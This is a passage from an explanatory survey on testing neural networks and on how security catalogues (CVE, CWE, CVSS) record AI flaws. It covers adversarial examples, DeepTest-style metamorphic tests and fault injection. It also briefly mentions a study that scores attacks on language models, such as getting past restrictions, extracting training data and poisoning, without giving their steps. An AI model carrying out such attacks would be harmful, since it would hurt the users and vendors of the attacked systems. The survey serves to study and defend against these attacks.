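where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester sets. Suppose there are three networks, λ₁ is 1, and we ignore the last term. If all three give "stop" a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker picture gets 0.8 from two of them and 0.3 from the chosen one, the total rises to 1.3.

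The last term makes the tests more varied. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and it counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold. The usual measure for software tests, how many lines of code they run, is useless here. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

The tool tested 15 networks for recognizing pictures, steering cars and detecting malware. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

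A disagreement about a digit shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one. The method also misses mistakes that all the networks share, and it works poorly on networks that are nearly identical. When two networks' training sets differed by one example in 60,000, the tool found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network because it uses a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond when the input changes. The relation can be exact for a program that calculates sines. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the approach to self-driving cars, gives the example sin(−i) = −sin(i). For a steering network, the rule is that adding rain to a picture of the road should hardly change the steering angle. Some change is acceptable because a car can take a bend safely at slightly different angles.

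To set the tolerance, Tian and colleagues use the network's ordinary errors. An altered picture passes if

(human driver's angle − network's angle on the altered picture)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The left side includes the angle that a human driver chose for the original picture. DeepTest therefore avoids labelling the new pictures, but it still needs labels for the old ones.

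The tolerance is generous, at almost 14 degrees for one network. Tian and colleagues give that network an MSE of 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for the maximum angle of 25 degrees. They mostly use λ = 5, which allows a squared difference of up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, or a difference of about 0.55. With this setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours in three networks, and Tian and colleagues judged 130 of them to be false alarms after looking at the pictures. The count depends heavily on λ, falling from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10 for added rain.

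Testers can also check a single output against rules that every correct answer must satisfy. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes six systems that label objects in traffic videos, and gives 243 rules about which labels can go together. At least 89% of the systems' predictions broke at least one rule. One system labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame. Some training labels also broke the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

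But counting broken rules is a poor way to measure quality. In a second example, models predicted a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period can't be lower than the risk over a shorter one, but the neural networks broke this rule at least once for more than 99% of patients. The type of model that broke it least often was also the least accurate by one standard measure. A count also ignores the size of each error, so a drop in predicted risk from 4.01% to 4.00% counts the same as a drop from 40% to 4%.

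### Is it still a 5?

Tools such as DeepXplore rely on the assumption that a changed picture keeps its original label. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. A network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs will still label a picture of a car "cat" or "dog", but the picture is not a valid input, so the label is not evidence of a defect.

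Riccio and Tonella ran five tools, including DeepXplore, on networks that classify handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The digit tests all started from pictures of a 5, and the object tests from pictures of pizza. The tools kept only pictures that the network apparently misclassified. Riccio and Tonella then showed these pictures to 220 people, with two people seeing each picture.

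Automated checks accepted 84% of the pictures as valid, but for house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid pictures from each tool still showed a 5. In one case, the network had supposedly failed to recognize a 5, but people saw a 1.

Sinvad, a tool that creates new pictures with a generative model, reported 100 house-number pictures as failures. The two assessors agreed on whether 74 of these showed a house number at all, and they accepted 67. Only 9% of the accepted pictures still showed a 5, which leaves about six confirmed failures out of the 100 reported. Across the five tools, the assessors disagreed about validity for 24% to 32% of the house-number pictures, so many of them were ambiguous.

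The problem varies by tool and task. With DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, 99% of the valid handwritten digits kept their original label. The study used only one starting class per task and 20 pizza pictures per tool, so the percentages may not hold for other digits or objects.

The automated checks reject a picture if it looks too different from the training data. One tool turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines, and the checks rejected nearly all of them, although the people judging them accepted 61% of those they agreed on. If no training photograph shows snow, the checks may discard the pictures of a stop sign in snow that would reveal the failure.

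### One weakness or 4,112?

A list of 6,339 failures is not very useful to a developer, who needs to know what they have in common. One way to find out is to record features of each input, such as the weather and the type of sign, and look for combinations with unusually many errors. Suppose the sign reader misreads 200 of 10,000 photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
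|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 100% |
| Snow | 300 | 60 | 20% | 30% |
| Stop signs in snow | 40 | 36 | 90% | 18% |

The description "stop signs in snow" predicts failure well but covers only 18% of the errors. "Snow" covers more of them, but the network reads 80% of snowy signs correctly. Neither is the true description of the defect. A developer needs the narrower description to reproduce the failure and the broader one to decide when the car may drive.

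Searching for groups also produces false patterns. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 760 groups. Even if the errors were spread at random, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 38 of these groups. A developer should therefore check any suspicious group on new photographs.

Grouping failures can change how serious a test result looks. Tian and colleagues break down their 6,339 failures by network and type of change, and 4,112 of them (65%) came from a single network in artificial fog. One could describe these as thousands of erroneous behaviours or as one network's inability to handle fog. Pei and colleagues also warn against judging tests by the number of disagreements.

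Retraining can test whether a group of failures shares a cause. Tian and colleagues retrained another of their networks with some of the foggy and rainy pictures. Its error on other foggy pictures fell from 0.18 to 0.10, close to its original error on clear ones. This suggests the failures in fog had a common cause that more training data could remove.

Developers can also group inputs by which neurons they activate. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of pictures of handwritten digits, where each picture activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for pictures of different digits. Failing inputs that activate many of the same neurons may therefore share a cause, but someone still has to look at the pictures to work out what they have in common.

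More recent work groups failures by cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that exploit patterns in the data and "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. This division comes from a dispute that began in 2019.

### Did the network do what training asked?

Researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the network that better training would remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these examples exploit patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label.

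In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose dogs have label y = 1 and cats have label y = −1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, because f then tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst small change to every picture.

For example, one feature might measure the animal's shape and another a faint texture in its fur, with both equal to 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. An attacker limited to slight changes in each pixel could shift the shape feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 2. In the worst case, the average falls from 1 to 0.9 for shape and from 1 to −1 for texture. Both features are useful, but only shape is robust, and training that rewards accuracy alone does not favor it.

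To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that a trained network gave it a wrong label. They then relabelled the picture to match, so a picture that clearly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

All the training labels looked wrong to a person. Yet in the version of the experiment that replaced each class with the next one on the list, the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, according to figures Nakkiran cites. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Learning from the visible shapes would have led to wrong answers, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes.

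Nakkiran replied that other adversarial examples are just bugs. He changed each picture so that one network would misclassify it while ten similar networks would still give the right label. This was meant to avoid patterns that the networks had all learned from the data. He then repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues:

| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures that fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
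| Altered pictures that fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's altered pictures fooled the target almost every time, but they contained nothing from which another network could learn to classify ordinary pictures.

He also built a task with no hidden patterns to exploit. A network had to distinguish black pictures from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task even if an attacker makes large changes to the pixels. But a network trained until it memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 to the pixels. A network whose training was stopped early did not have this weakness, so the weakness came from memorizing wrong labels.

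In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept Nakkiran's results and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argue that removing the bugs would not remove all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes in a footnote to their own paper and cite Nakkiran's examples there, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

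Eric Wallace questions what the experiment shows in his reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, because a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unaltered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues see this as the same effect. If a network mislabels a horse on green grass as a frog, a second network trained on that label can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

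Later papers dispute what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that the patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone.

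Whether an adversarial example reveals a defect depends partly on whether it exploits a useful pattern. If it does, the network did what it was trained to do, and the mistake was to train it only for accuracy. This fits Kästner's view that a model is a specification that can be a poor fit for its task. Developers then have to change the training goal, for example by training the network to withstand the worst small change to each picture.

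If an adversarial example exploits a blind spot in one set of weights, the word "bug" fits better, because the pattern doesn't help with ordinary pictures and a newly trained network rarely shares the weakness. Replacing the weights may not help much, though, because the new network probably has blind spots of its own. Nakkiran found one near almost every picture he tried.

If a sticker makes a car drive past a stop sign, the risk to a passenger is the same whether the sticker exploits a real pattern or a blind spot.

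### Signs of bad data during training

Wrong outputs are a late sign of bad data, so Shah and colleagues looked for earlier signs. They studied networks that help programmers with tasks such as finding vulnerable code, duplicate bug reports or program changes likely to introduce defects. They trained each network on clean data and on data with known problems, and recorded the weights and gradients during training. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and is used in training to adjust the weights.

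With flawed code data, the gradients became unstable and the networks learned in a biased way. With flawed text, the networks memorized noise and did worse on new examples. Similar signs appeared in networks trained on six other datasets, but not in networks trained on cleaned versions. A developer could therefore notice a problem before the network makes a decision that matters.

The signs are less clear for numerical data about software projects. The paper's abstract reports exploding gradients, which grow out of control, while its introduction reports the opposite, vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero. Unstable gradients and memorized noise can have other causes, such as a badly chosen learning rate, so they give a developer reason to inspect the data but do not prove that the data are at fault.

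The study also shows how hard it is to define a defect in data. Shah and colleagues say that a data bug exists when a step in preparing the data gives a result that differs from the expected one. This definition fits a wrong label or a missing conversion, but they also count class imbalance, where one class is much more common than another, as a data bug. In studies they cite, only 5% to 26% of program files contained defects. Data with those proportions describe the software accurately, and no step in preparing them went wrong, but a network trained on them may still learn to overlook defective files.

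### Questions with many good answers

Language models can also fail because of bad data, misleading cues, unfamiliar or ambiguous questions, or deliberate manipulation. Yu and colleagues count text with the wrong meaning as a failure of an AI service, including hallucinations (invented statements presented as fact). But the tests described above assume that each input has one right answer, or a narrow range of them.

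Let A(q) be the set of acceptable answers to a question q. An answer is wrong if it is not in A(q). For a clear photograph of a stop sign, A(q) contains one label, so if two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. The same holds for the food order in Gu and colleagues' 2026 study of inference engines, where the only correct total was $29. But if someone asks for a dinner idea, one model may suggest soup and another curry, and both answers are in A(q).

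Metamorphic relations have the same limit. Listing the dishes of the food order in a different sequence must not change the total, but rewording the request for a dinner idea may well change the suggestion, which is not evidence of a defect. Even when only one answer is right, a model can express it in many ways, so someone has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

Testers can have another language model compare the two answers, but its mistakes then affect the result. In their 2026 study of PyTorch, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that simply asking a language model whether an alarm was a real bug hardly helped. A model may be much better at comparing two short answers than at judging software behaviour, as that task required, so testers need to measure its accuracy on the task they use it for.

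Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A single wrong answer is a failure, but a description of the defect should include an error rate. If a model gets a question wrong in 30 of 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 10% to 20%. One right answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the model already answered correctly most of the time.

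Rules that every acceptable answer must satisfy carry over best to tasks with many acceptable answers. Giunchiglia and colleagues could reject "red and green" for a traffic light without knowing its actual colour. Similarly, a tester can reject ham in a vegetarian dinner without a list of all good dinners. Such rules catch only some wrong answers, since a vegetarian recipe that nobody could cook would pass.

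Testers can also group failures on text by features of the input, such as the topic, language or length of the question, but the group does not reveal the cause. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a faulty engine made a model answer $100 instead of $29. A tester who filed this under "arithmetic questions" might have retrained the model, even though the fault was in the engine.

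## How do security catalogues record and score wrong decisions?

Security teams keep records of software flaws separate from developers' bug reports, and a flaw must be a vulnerability to be included. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy. The policy may be unwritten, such as a rule that strangers must not run programs on a company's computers. A sticker designed to make cars misread a stop sign arguably violates such a policy, while snow on the sign does not.

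Three systems organize most of this work:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each vulnerability in a product an identifier, such as CVE-2019-16778.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of mistake, such as writing past the end of a reserved area of memory.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) turns the answers to eight questions about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10.

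MITRE, an American non-profit organization, runs CVE and CWE, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS.

CVE-2019-16778 is a memory error in TensorFlow. The framework converted a 64-bit integer to a 32-bit one, which can't hold numbers above about 2.1 billion, so it could write outside the memory it had reserved. The mistake is in a known piece of code, and developers can correct it and release a new version. A security team can then use a scanner that checks version numbers to find every computer with an older version.

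A misread stop sign fits badly in a security catalogue because no line of code contains the mistake, and a retrained network may have new blind spots. Many products may also use similar networks without their makers disclosing it, which would leave a scanner with no record of the network to look up.

### Searching for crashes

For *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Lai, Chen and colleagues collected 3,049 vulnerabilities from five open-source projects, up to January 2023. They started from official CVE records and added code changes on GitHub that looked like security fixes. Two of the researchers then read and labelled each case.

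| Project | Vulnerabilities in the study | Official CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

TensorFlow was the only one of the five that published its own security advisories, and it also had by far the most C++ code, where memory errors typically arise. The table therefore doesn't show that TensorFlow is the least secure.

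Lai and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into seven root causes. Poor control of memory and other resources caused the most, with 950 cases. Wrong calculations caused 418, and poor control of parallel steps caused 112. The remaining causes were missing protection, unhandled special cases, unchecked inputs or outputs, and breaches of coding rules. The vulnerabilities matched 72 CWE types, but nearly 9% (about 270) fitted none of them well.

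The examples in the "wrong calculations" category are mostly divisions by zero and integers that grow too large for their memory, rather than wrong outputs. Lai and colleagues also proposed new types specific to deep learning. Almost 97% of the cases in these types came from failing to check an algorithm's settings or the properties of an array, such as its size.

The search terms help explain this pattern. Lai and colleagues searched for words such as "crash", "segmentation fault", "out of memory", "null pointer", "attack" and "denial of service", but had no term for wrong results, misclassification or low accuracy. A developer who fixed the Keras bug that Tambon and colleagues describe might have titled the change "correct mean loss for a short last batch", which matches none of the terms. The search still found a few wrong outputs, for example through the term "race condition", which describes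 code whose result depends on which of two parallel steps finishes first.

Lai and colleagues also tuned their search terms on TensorFlow's security advisories, so the search favours flaws like those that security teams already report. They report that the search was 82.39% accurate on GitHub. That figure is close to the share of matching changes they later counted as vulnerabilities, so we can learn little from it about the flaws the search missed. The study is good evidence that memory errors and missing checks are common in these frameworks, but it can't show how often an attacker could exploit a bug that produces wrong outputs.

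A memory error can cause a wrong decision. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) report flaws in software that TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch depend on. Fifteen of these flaws received CVE identifiers, and eleven of those were in OpenCV, a library that reads and processes images. They list a crash or a denial of service as the potential threat for 12 of the 15, but point out that an attacker who can write to the program's memory could overwrite the classification result or make the program skip part of the model.

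Xiao and colleagues warn that insufficient training is hard to tell from deliberate manipulation. A security team that saw only the wrong label might therefore blame the training.

### A flaw that belongs to no product

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings about software flaws, published note VU#425163. The note covers a flaw in the learned behaviour of classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. CERT/CC describes the flaw as a vulnerability in the algorithm, not in any one product.

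In its formal statement, a network gives an input x the label y, and an attacker can find an input x′ that differs from x by less than ε and gets a different label of the attacker's choice. This claim would be too strong if ε could be arbitrarily small, because a network's scores normally change only slightly when its input changes slightly. A clearly recognized stop sign, for example, keeps its label if the change is small enough.

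In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding an input that causes a wrong decision took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended training on altered examples and protecting the rest of the system.

Three of the note's four writers then worked with Galyardt on a thought experiment about what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. They applied version 3.0 of the CVE rules to the note:

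- If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, it counts as one. But nobody owns gradient descent.
- A flaw should also count if it violates a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that a limit on wrong answers could be such a policy. This resembles the rate criterion for defects, except that an attacker chooses the inputs. A sign reader that misreads 2% of ordinary signs could misread every sign that the attacker has altered.
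- If there is no secure way to use a method, all the products that use it share one identifier. There is a precedent in MD5, an insecure method of computing digital fingerprints, which has its own CVE identifier.

Under these rules, the note seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier, but several people at CERT/CC thought it belonged in CWE, as a type of weakness. Attackers can reach some models much more easily than others, and many organizations require their staff to promptly repair anything with a CVE identifier, which they cannot do when no repair is known. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

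Another option was to give CVE identifiers to individual trained models. The example was a T-shirt pattern that stopped two object detectors from recognizing the person wearing it. A named model is easier to track than an algorithm, and the advice can be more specific, such as adding infrared cameras. But all known models had weaknesses of this kind, so every new release would come with open CVEs.

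Something similar may already have happened. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login, by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

### From 10.0 to 3.3

Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw with CVSS version 3.1, under which assessors should consider the "reasonable worst case". The worst case for an algorithm has no clear bound, since someone could use gradient descent to train a toy or the steering of a car. They chose a case in which an attacker forces a car to change lanes, which could make it crash.

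The table compares their answers with those for the same flaw in a program that sorts holiday photographs on an offline computer. In that program, the attack works only if the user opens an altered picture, and the worst result is a photograph in the wrong folder. The numbers are the CVSS weights for each answer.

| Question | Car | Weight | Photo sorter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 | Locally, through a file | 0.55 |
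| How complex is the attack? | Low | 0.77 | Low | 0.77 |
| What access rights does it require? | None | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 | Yes | 0.62 |
| Does it affect other components? | Yes | Different formula | No | Standard formula |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | High | 0.56 | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | High | 0.56 | None | 0 |

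Integrity means that information is correct, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. For the car, the first four weights give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

The three losses combine into one number, L:

L = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) = 1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.8064.

Since the attack affects other components, the impact is

7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.846 − 0.088 = 5.758.

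CVSS adds exploitability and impact, then multiplies the sum by 1.08, again because other components are affected. It caps the result, 1.08 × 9.645 = 10.416, at the maximum of 10.0.

For the photo sorter, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835. L is 0.22, and the standard formula gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412. The sum is 3.247, which CVSS rounds up to 3.3.

The two programs could contain the same network with the same weights. Their scores differ because of how an attacker reaches the network and what happens to its output, neither of which is a property of gradient descent.

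The score for the car also depends on debatable choices. None of the eight questions is about injuries, so Spring and colleagues accounted for a possible crash by recording a high loss of availability. The score falls to 8.6 if an assessor decides that a wrong lane change affects only integrity, and to 7.5 if the assessor also treats the car and its network as one component. The published note shows a base score of 0 because CERT/CC left all the answers blank.

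Spring and colleagues doubted that a score of 10.0 was reasonable, and suspected that the problem was CVSS and not the flaw. They added that a base score alone should not determine what a security team repairs first, although many organizations give it a lot of weight. CVSS also does not measure a network's error rate, so a network that an attacker can fool once in fifty attempts could get the same score as one that fails every time.

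### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CVSS and three other scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks from each of seven types, including attempts to get around a model's restrictions, extract its training data and corrupt it during training. They averaged the scores proposed by three language-model systems and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

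One paper concludes that the attack scores it examined varied too little to be useful. In DREAD, a system that rates five factors from 0 to 10, nearly all the damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9. The CVSS scores for extraction and inference attacks show a similar pattern. Extraction attacks recover training data or other hidden information from a model, while inference attacks only determine whether a particular record was in the training data. All 16 of these attacks scored either 6.8 or 8.6, depending only on whether the scorers rated the attack's complexity as high or low.

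Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider extraction slightly more harmful than inference, but the average CVSS score was 7.5 for extraction and 8.2 for inference. Inference scored higher because it was easier to carry out, while the loss of confidentiality was rated high for both.

CVSS scores did vary, from 5.3 to 9.3, for attacks that corrupt a model during training. Little variation does not by itself prove that a scoring system is poor, because equally dangerous attacks should get equal scores. The researchers would have needed a separate measure of the harm each attack causes to show that CVSS ranks attacks wrongly.

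Using language models as scorers is another weakness. The researchers checked the models' CVSS answers against the official ones for nine older vulnerabilities, and they matched for seven. But the official scores had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Spring and colleagues had expected SSVC, a system they helped to develop, to adapt better to machine learning. SSVC recommends how urgently to act instead of calculating a number. In this test, it recommended immediate action for 28 of the 32 attacks in four of the types, so it didn't help much to decide which attacks to handle first.

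### Proposals for AI-specific records

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with its own identifiers (AI-CVE) and types of weakness (AI-CWE). Each record would have 15 fields, which include details of the model and a root cause that may lie in the data, as well as usual fields such as the vendor and the date. An accompanying "bill of materials" would list the model's data sources, the software it depends on and its intended uses.

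This would let a company that reads about a flaw in a public model check whether its own product contains that model. Records could also list poor training data as the cause of a flaw, even when every line of code is correct.

Scoring severity remains a problem. Fazelnia and colleagues note that a flaw can make decisions worse without any obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that a model's weaknesses can change as it learns. They suggest rescoring flaws regularly and adding new measures, such as sensitivity to adversarial examples, but leave the method to future research.

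Their sample record, for an attack that reveals whether someone's data was used in training, gives a severity of 9.0 without a calculation. Their sample AI-CWE entry rates a whole type of weakness, inadequate filtering of inputs, as "High to Critical", so the same rating would apply to the photo sorter and the car. None of the 15 fields records how often the model gives a wrong answer.

Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish, but Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish without warning anyone. It is also unclear whom they should warn about a flaw in an algorithm. CERT/CC notified no vendors about its note on gradient descent, because the note described no specific product.

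### Is the model or the application at fault?

MITRE has had a CWE type for adversarial examples, *CWE-1039*, since 2018. It covers products that use machine learning to recognize things such as images or speech but don't properly detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. MITRE warns that if a product bases security decisions on the model's answers, any misclassification can create a vulnerability. The consequences listed in the entry include "Varies by Context". MITRE also tells users to look carefully for the original mistake before choosing this type, because this part of the list lacks more specific entries.

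In 2020 CWE-1039 was the only type of its kind, and Spring and colleagues thought at least ten more were needed. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, published in April 2026, lists four:

| Type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product doesn't properly handle inputs altered to cause a wrong classification |
| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't adequately check what a generative model produces |
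| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that lets a model confuse a user's text with the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

CWE-1434, which MITRE files under "Expected Behavior Violation", comes closest to the rate criterion. It requires an "unacceptably high" rate of wrong outputs, so someone still has to decide what rate is unacceptable. It also applies only when the model's settings cause the errors, so it would not cover a model that is wrong just as often because of its training.

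A broader list, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, adds 13 ordinary weakness types that often occur in AI products, such as missing access checks. This brings the total to 17 of the 944 weaknesses in CWE. MITRE writes that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses they exploit, but it accepts that insecure behaviour can come from data as well as code.

The chip maker NVIDIA takes a firmer position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues, for example, that a model is working normally when someone copies it by asking it many questions, and that the application should have limited access or revealed less. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in not having CVEs assigned to them. But the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, heard a similar view from its working group on AI. The group, which had drafted guidance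 on when to assign identifiers, stressed that most problems arise in applications and not in models.

This is convincing for a chatbot that reveals passwords because its developers gave it access to them, but less so for a face recognition system that accepts a stranger. In that case the wrong decision is itself the security failure, and better training may fix it, as it did for Face ID.

Companies that assign identifiers for their own products can also affect what gets recorded. OpenAI (2025) assigns them to technical flaws that outsiders find and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Whether a wrong answer could qualify depends on what counts as integrity. Spring and colleagues treated a forced misclassification as a loss of integrity, but a company could reserve the term for tampering with its files. Spring and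 colleagues also worked with older CVE rules, which the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* have since replaced.

The American standards agency NIST classifies attacks instead of flaws. Spring and colleagues criticized a draft of its taxonomy for ignoring established security terms and problems that arise after deployment. NIST published a finished version in 2024 and revised it in March 2025, adding more on generative models. Because the taxonomy is based on an attacker's goals and abilities, it has no category for a network that misreads a snow-covered sign when no attacker is involved.

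*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about adversarial attacks. Records of wrong decisions seem to be rare. An unofficial count from 2026, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, lists three CVEs under that type, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) puts the total number of CVEs at 327,000. The count of three may miss cases filed under another type or none.

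The few existing records show when a wrong decision fits a security catalogue. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, the face and fingerprint login for Windows. An attacker at the computer could use altered input to pass as someone else, and the flaw is rated medium severity. GCVE's *CWE-1039* lists a flaw in Snort, a program that detects network attacks. The flaw let outsiders bypass rules that Cisco's customers had set. Both flaws affect named products with a known vendor, and both products are meant to keep attackers out.

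## Why does the code not show how serious a defect is?

A CVSS score depends on what people use a network for, but the effect of a defect is hard to predict even before anyone uses the model. A developer can have the complete source code, know which line is wrong, and still not know whether the fault will cost the model half its accuracy or nothing at all. There are three main obstacles:

- Training can compensate for a fault. Suppose a bug halves one of the numbers that enter a network, both in training and in use. If the network would have multiplied this number x by a weight w, it can learn the weight 2w instead, and 2w × x/2 = wx. If the bug appears only after training, the weight is still w and the result is wrong.
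- Chance can hide a fault. A small loss of accuracy can disappear in the ordinary variation between training runs.
- The effect depends on data that the code does not contain. A line that mishandles negative numbers does no damage if all the numbers are positive.

### 1,832 faulty programs

Studies of bug reports miss the faults that nobody notices. Jia, Zhong and colleagues therefore made their own bugs in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* They started with a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, in three versions built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. A tool then made small deliberate changes, called mutations, one at a time in the program or the library it uses, and only in lines that the program runs. For example, it replaced a plus sign with a minus sign, swapped True and False, or added 1 to a number.

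Each mutated version trained a model on the same 10,662 reviews. More than half finished without an error message:

| Library | Mutated versions | Finished normally | Crashed | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 517 | 297 (57%) | 217 | 3 |
| TensorFlow | 461 | 266 (58%) | 195 | 0 |
| Keras | 854 | 538 (63%) | 315 | 1 |

"Finished normally" means only that the program printed its results in the usual format. One version reported an accuracy of 884,543 because the tool had replaced a division with a multiplication. Such an error is easy to notice, but only five versions reported impossible accuracies. For Theano and TensorFlow, the accuracies of the mutated versions did not differ significantly from those of the original program. For Keras they did, but the difference was no longer significant after Jia and colleagues removed the impossible values.

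This result is weaker evidence that the individual bugs were harmless than it may seem. The statistical test compared all the mutated versions together with the original, so it could miss a few ruined models among hundreds of good ones. Fifty accuracies were far below the usual range and 10 were far above it. The researchers also ran each mutated version only once. One did better than most runs of the original, but its advantage disappeared when they ran it ten more times.

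We also can't tell from the study how often training compensated for a fault, because some mutations did not change the calculation. In one case, Keras took the wrong branch of an "if" statement, but both branches ran the same instruction, so the result was the same. With other settings, this mutation could have changed the result. The settings are in the program that calls Keras, so a reviewer who reads only the mutated code doesn't know them.

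### Adding 1 to a number

Similar mistakes can have very different effects. Of the 275 Keras versions in which the tool added 1 to a number, 224 (81%) finished normally. But in the TensorFlow program, adding 1 to the learning rate of 0.001 made the training steps about a thousand times larger, which significantly affected accuracy.

Another mutation raised a Keras setting called label smoothing from 0 to 1. Label smoothing makes training labels less absolute by replacing a label y, which is 0 or 1, with

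y(1 − s) + s/2,

where s is the setting. If s is 0, the labels stay as they are. If s is 1, every label becomes 0.5, so the network can no longer learn which reviews are positive. Accuracy fell significantly.

An expert could predict both effects by reading the code, since it is clear what the two numbers do. It is much harder to predict the effect of a number deep inside a library when many later calculations depend on it. Training time is sometimes a better clue than accuracy. For example, one mutation made Keras stop training early, so a run took 6 seconds instead of about 60.

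### One pair of runs or twenty

Because of this variation, training a model once with a fault and once without it proves little. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore train each version 20 times. Their tool makes mutations modelled on real faults, such as wrong labels, missing training data or an unsuitable loss function. They derived 35 kinds of mutation from three earlier collections of faults, left out faults that always cause a crash, and built 24 into the tool.

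DeepCrime counts a mutation as having an effect only if it meets two conditions:

- The difference is statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect, must be below 0.05.
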